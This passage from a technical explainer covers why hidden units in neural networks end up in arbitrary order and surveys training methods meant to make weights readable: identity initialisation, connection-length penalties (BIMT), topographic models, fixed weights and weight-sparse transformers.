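*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to point the other way. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts and fitted the rotation R that best maps one model's stream onto another's. A sparse autoencoder (a small network that breaks stream vectors down into features) trained on one model failed on a second, reconstructing its stream worse than always predicting the average would. After the rotation, it worked almost as well as on its own model. McCann concludes that the streams differ by an essentially random rotation. He reports that the distance ‖R − I‖ is within 0.1% of √(2 × 512) = 32, the value expected for random rotations, and that the eigenvalues of R also fit.

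But a random reordering of 512 coordinates would be almost the same distance from the identity, because this distance depends only on the trace of R, which is close to zero in both cases. Its eigenvalues would also be spread fairly evenly around the unit circle. Checking the entries of R would be a more direct test, since a random rotation has entries of about 0.04 in magnitude, while a reordering has one entry of 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. The evidence so far is also consistent with a stream in which most axes are arbitrary but a few are not. If five coordinates in one model corresponded to five in another and a random rotation mixed the other 507, the distance and the eigenvalues would hardly change.

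### What one can read in any order

Several quantities describe a weight matrix W between labelled inputs and hidden units without depending on the order of the units.

| Quantity | Also unchanged if the hidden axis is rotated? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | Yes | Which inputs the matrix acts on |
| Set of unit norms (row lengths) | No | What each unit responds to |
| WᵀW | Yes | How the units divide the work |
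| Output of a model built to ignore unit order | Not in general | Any explanation of its answer |

In ReLU networks, the length of a unit's incoming weights depends on the unit's arbitrary scale, so one should multiply it by the length of the outgoing weights, which cancels the scale.

The last row of the table refers to networks that take other networks as input, for example to predict their accuracy. They ignore the order of the input network's units by adding up contributions from all of them, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues represent a network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. Their encoder works through the graph layer by layer, as the network itself would. Each unit receives a sum of messages, one per incoming connection,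 each combining the connection's weight with the state of the unit it comes from. They tested the encoder on small networks that each store a single image. The task was to identify what the image shows from the weights. On networks storing CIFAR-100 images, the encoder improved on the best earlier accuracy by about 10%.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiddenProbe, a model that reads a network's responses instead of its weights. It feeds the network a set of learned test inputs, records the values of all hidden units and processes them without regard to the units' order. These responses can contain as much information as the weights. If the activation function is invertible, as tanh is, inverting it gives linear equations for each layer's weights. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost all networks with smooth, invertible activations, slightly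 more test inputs than there are units in the widest layer determine every weight. For ReLU networks, they show that no finite number of test inputs can determine even the function the network computes, because two networks can differ by a narrow bump between the test inputs.

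## Can training be made to leave the weights in a readable order?

Training can be made to leave the weights in a readable order, at least partly, though this usually lowers accuracy or takes more computing power. Hidden units normally end up in a random order because nothing in the starting weights, the loss or the architecture distinguishes one position from another. Researchers have changed each of these by starting layers at the identity, adding a penalty to the loss that depends on the units' positions, or fixing or removing some of the weights.

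Putting a network's units in a meaningful order doesn't necessarily make the network readable, because each unit can still respond to a blend of features. Units that each respond to a single feature can also be in random order. Position penalties mainly improve the order of the units, while sparse weights mainly improve what each unit represents.

### Starting at the identity

If a layer's starting weights are the identity matrix, hidden unit 1 copies input 1, hidden unit 2 copies input 2, and so on. The units therefore start in a meaningful order, and training preserves it if the weights don't change much.

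Trained weights don't always have to look scrambled. In *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, Hardt and Ma (2016) studied deep linear networks that compute (I + A_ℓ) … (I + A₁)x. They proved that, with enough layers, such a network can represent any target matrix R with a positive determinant while every layer stays close to the identity. Each A then stretches a vector by a factor of at most (4π + 3γ)/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers and γ measures how far R's largest and smallest singular values are from 1. They also proved that if every A has a largest singular value below 1, the gradient is zero only at the best possible solution.

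This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent stays near the identity long enough to find the solution. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, examined what happens when every layer starts at exactly I and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. If the target is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues, gradient descent finds it. All L layers stay equal throughout training, and each ends up as the L-th root of the target. With ten layers, for example:

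```
target =  2.5  1.5        each layer =  1.074  0.074
          1.5  2.5                      0.074  1.074
```

Every layer has a clear diagonal, so the units stay in the same order, but what each one represents changes gradually. After five layers, unit 1 holds 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ instead of x₁.

The method fails if a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue and the number of layers is even. One such target is a permuted identity that swaps inputs 1 and 2 and also swaps inputs 3 and 4. Its determinant is 1, so by Hardt and Ma's theorem a deep enough network can compute it with near-identity layers. But all the layers treat inputs 1 and 2 alike at the start, and gradient descent preserves this. The part of each layer that acts on this pair always has the form

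```
a  b
b  a
```

and multiplies the difference x₁ − x₂ by a − b. The swap has to multiply this difference by −1, while L equal layers multiply it by (a − b)^L, which can't be negative when L is even. Training with small steps instead shrinks the difference towards zero, so the network outputs the average of x₁ and x₂ in both places. An identity start can therefore prevent a network from learning a shuffled copy.

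Bartlett and colleagues show that it doesn't help to penalise the distance from the identity or to force each layer to stay within a fixed distance of it. A little random noise in the starting weights would break the tie, but they note that learning is then very slow if the weights start close enough to the identity. For targets that aren't symmetric, their proof that plain gradient descent succeeds covers only those near the identity. The constants in the proof limit the Frobenius distance to about 0.04, though the real limit may well be larger.

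Hardt and Ma also trained convolutional residual networks whose blocks compute x + V ReLU(Ux + s). If U, V and s all start at zero, each block is an exact identity, but every gradient inside it is zero too, so it can't learn. They therefore started the weights as small Gaussian noise, "mainly as a symmetry breaker", but this noise also makes the units inside each block exchangeable. The networks reached an error of 6.38% on CIFAR-10, against 6.43% for the best network in the original work on residual networks.

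### A penalty on long connections

Brains have a reason to keep connected cells close together, because long connections use energy and space and cause delays. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added a similar cost to the training of artificial networks. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), has three steps:

1. Give every unit a position. Each layer forms a horizontal row of width A, with its units evenly spaced, and consecutive rows are a distance y apart.
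2. Add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of every connection's length times the absolute value of its weight. The length is the sideways distance plus y. Biases count as connections of length y.
3. At regular intervals (every 200 training steps in most of the experiments), pick the units in each layer with the largest total weight. Exchange each of them with whichever unit in the same layer shortens the connections most, if any exchange does.

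Suppose there are four inputs and four hidden units, with A = 2 and y = 0.1, so that neighbours are 0.5 apart. With four weights of 1 on the diagonal, the penalty is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If hidden units 1 to 4 read inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2, as in the earlier permuted identity, the connections move six places sideways in total and the penalty is 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 3.4. The ordinary loss and weight decay are the same for both.

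Gradient descent would have difficulty getting from the second arrangement to the first, because units would have to swap places gradually, and the loss usually rose when Brea and colleagues forced two units to do this. Swapping whole units in one step avoids the problem. Here three swaps are enough, taking the inputs that the units read from (3, 1, 4, 2) to (1, 3, 4, 2), then to (1, 2, 4, 3) and finally to (1, 2, 3, 4).

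The penalty also discourages mixing, because it sums absolute values instead of squares. The rows (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0) have the same sum of squares, but their absolute values sum to 1.4 and 1. The penalty discourages mixing even with A = 0, when BIMT becomes the standard L1 penalty. The absolute values therefore favour a permuted identity over a dense rotation, and the distances favour a diagonal over other permutations.

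Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on eight small tasks:

| Task | Result without BIMT | Result with BIMT | What the trained layout showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with separate inputs | Loss 0.0058 | 0.0074 | Two separate modules |
| Three formulas that share squares | Loss 0.000011 | 0.000085 | Three active units in one layer, one per square |
| Square root of a sum of squares | Loss 0.00012 | 0.0013 | One unit that closely tracks the sum |
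| Separating two half-moon shapes | 100% | 100% | Six useful hidden units |
| Addition modulo 59 | 100% | 100% | Three branches, like a tree |
| Combining permutations of four objects | 100% | 100% | Nine active embedding coordinates |
| Inferring a slope from one example (transformer) | Loss 0.000072 | 0.00018 | The slope spread over several units |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.0% | Outputs 1 and 7 next to each other |

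They say performance dropped modestly or not at all. That is fair for the classification tasks, but the loss on the third formula, though still small, rose about elevenfold.

The layouts are easy to read but still need interpreting. In modular addition, removing any one of the three branches lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The branches probably supply different parts of the answer, as the waves of different frequency do in Gromov's formula. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters in a majority vote, but if three voters agreed, removing one would not change the result.

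In the permutation task, the number of active coordinates was nine, the same as the number of entries in a 3 × 3 matrix that can represent each permutation. But the values in the network were not a linear transformation of those entries, and the best fit that Liu and colleagues found left 56% of the squared size unexplained. In the transformer, no single unit determined the slope, so even a tidy layout can contain units whose meaning depends on other units.

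The order is also not unique. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights for modular addition, the later connections changed considerably, though the modules stayed mostly in the same places. By default, the method can also swap inputs and outputs, so a unit's position shows only which other units it works with. For the digits, they kept the pixels in place. All the experiments ran on a laptop-class processor in at most two hours, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the method would work for large language models.

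### Maps of similar units

Topographic models place units with similar behaviour next to each other, as parts of the brain's cortex do. Researchers have trained such models at a larger scale than BIMT.

In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) arrange the units of a layer on a two-dimensional sheet. For example, 3,072 units would fill a 48 × 64 sheet. The weights from each input to all the units form an image on the sheet. They blur each image by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. They then add a term to the usual training objective that favours high cosine similarity between the original and blurred images. A factor τ sets the strength of this term.

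Like descrambling, this penalty is designed to make the order along the hidden axis smooth. Descrambling rotates an already trained layer, but this penalty changes what the network learns, so neighbouring units in the network itself have similar incoming weights.

The drop in performance depends on τ and on how many layers have the penalty. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy dropped by 3% when Deb and colleagues used the penalty in eight places, compared with 6% for an earlier topographic method. At the strongest setting, τ = 50, the drop was 25%. GPT-Neo models with 125 million parameters scored about as well with the penalty as without it on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and a second family of language models came close to their ordinary versions.

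The penalty doesn't specify which features should be neighbours. In the ResNet-18, units that respond to faces were near those that respond to bodies and separate from those that respond to scenes, as in the visual cortex. Faces and bodies may well produce similar units in ordinary networks too, in which case the penalty only brings those units together.

Smoother maps tended to have lower effective dimensionality, meaning that their units' responses varied in fewer independent ways. One would expect this if neighbouring units partly duplicate each other. A region of the sheet can therefore have a recognisable meaning even if no single unit in it does.

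Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, apply a similar idea to the units' activity rather than their weights. They place 784 units per layer on a 28 × 28 grid and add the penalty

½(1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists how strongly each pair of units is correlated and d lists the inverse distance between them. The penalty is small when nearby units are active together and distant ones aren't. To save computation, they calculate it in five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer.

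Each layer has its own random grid positions. When Rathi and colleagues used the same positions in every layer, the model satisfied the penalty by passing one spatial pattern from layer to layer. With different positions, each layer has to form its own map, and drawing that map requires the recorded positions.

The final validation loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the penalty, so perplexity was about 11.5% higher. The model scored slightly lower on BLiMP and about the same on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Units that respond more strongly to verbs formed clusters, as did units that respond more strongly to nouns. The clustering was only moderate for individual units and became strong after Rathi and colleagues blurred the activity to imitate a brain scanner. Blurring makes any neighbouring units look more alike, so the moderate figure better reflects the model's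 own order.

One can also build the layout into the connections. *Topoformer* (2025) restricts some connections in a transformer to nearby units and reports topographic organisation in every layer of a BERT model, without a significant loss of performance. Rathi and colleagues point out that this design has only one attention head per layer, while theirs keeps the usual multiple heads and full connectivity.

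### Fixing some of the weights

A network can lose its permutation symmetry without gaining a readable order. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) fix a few randomly chosen weights in each row of a weight matrix at random values and train the rest. The fixed weights have a standard deviation of around 1, compared with about 0.03 for trained weights, and are in different columns in each row.

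Suppose unit 1 has a fixed weight of 1.2 from input 1, while unit 2 has a trained weight of 0.02 from the same input. If the two units exchanged roles, unit 1 would need the weight 0.02, which it can't have. Each unit's fixed weights therefore identify it. A second version leaves the weights alone and replaces the activation function with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix F:

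f(x) = sigmoid(Fx) · x, multiplied entry by entry.

If all hidden units have distinct identities, separately trained networks with the same fixed values should be easier to average without any matching. Lim and colleagues measured the loss barrier at the midpoint:

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, after Git Re-Basin | Fixed weights | Mixing activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
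| ResNet, 8 times normal width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.49 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Fixing weights lowered the barrier more than reordering did. But the trained networks were often about as far apart in weight space as ordinary ones, so a low barrier doesn't mean their heat maps look alike.

Lim and colleagues got more direct evidence by training a simple fully connected network to predict an image classifier's accuracy from a plain list of its weights. This works well only if each position in the list has much the same role in every classifier. The rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.39 for ordinary classifiers and 0.86 for those with fixed weights. Part of the gain must have another cause, because a predictor that ignores the order of the units also improved, from 0.62 to 0.86.

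Networks with fixed weights could take longer to train, especially when the settings made them very different from ordinary networks, but they tended to overfit less. A 16-layer fully connected Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed weights and 14% without them.

The order is the same in every run that shares the fixed values, but it isn't meaningful, because those values are random, like Ziyin's offsets. Lim and colleagues did not explore interpretability in depth, and nothing in the method pushes a unit to represent a single feature.

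### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) left the units in arbitrary order and instead gave each unit so few connections that a person can follow them.

They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code with AdamW (Adam with weight decay). After each step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of non-zero weights fell from 100% at the start of training to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations non-zero.

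This procedure treats all hidden units alike, so it commutes with reordering them. A heat map of such a matrix would show a few scattered dots, however clear their roles. (One could sort the units afterwards with exchanges like those in BIMT.)

Sparsity restricts mixing, because rotating a sparse matrix usually fills it with non-zero entries. An invertible n × n matrix needs at least n non-zero entries, one in each row and column. If it has exactly n, it is a permuted identity whose non-zero entries can take any non-zero values. A network that had to copy its input through n linear units with as few non-zero weights as possible would therefore have to learn such a matrix, even without an activation function.

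To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well when every other node is frozen at its average value. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing just the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

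The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

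The two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly find this circuit by reading the weights alone.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to estimate the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a diagram of the circuit, because the prediction could have failed. The circuit would still be hard to find by reading weights, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

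Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because those circuits seemed simple. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, so superposition was reduced but not eliminated. Some nodes with a clear role in one task also had other roles in ordinary text.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

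They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results on four-layer models.

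*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of individual weights rather than circuits. It does this in one of Gao and colleagues' models, in a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and in the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights passed the tests in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. A weight in a dense model can contribute differently to many circuits, so no one explanation would cover it even if the weights were perfectly ordered.
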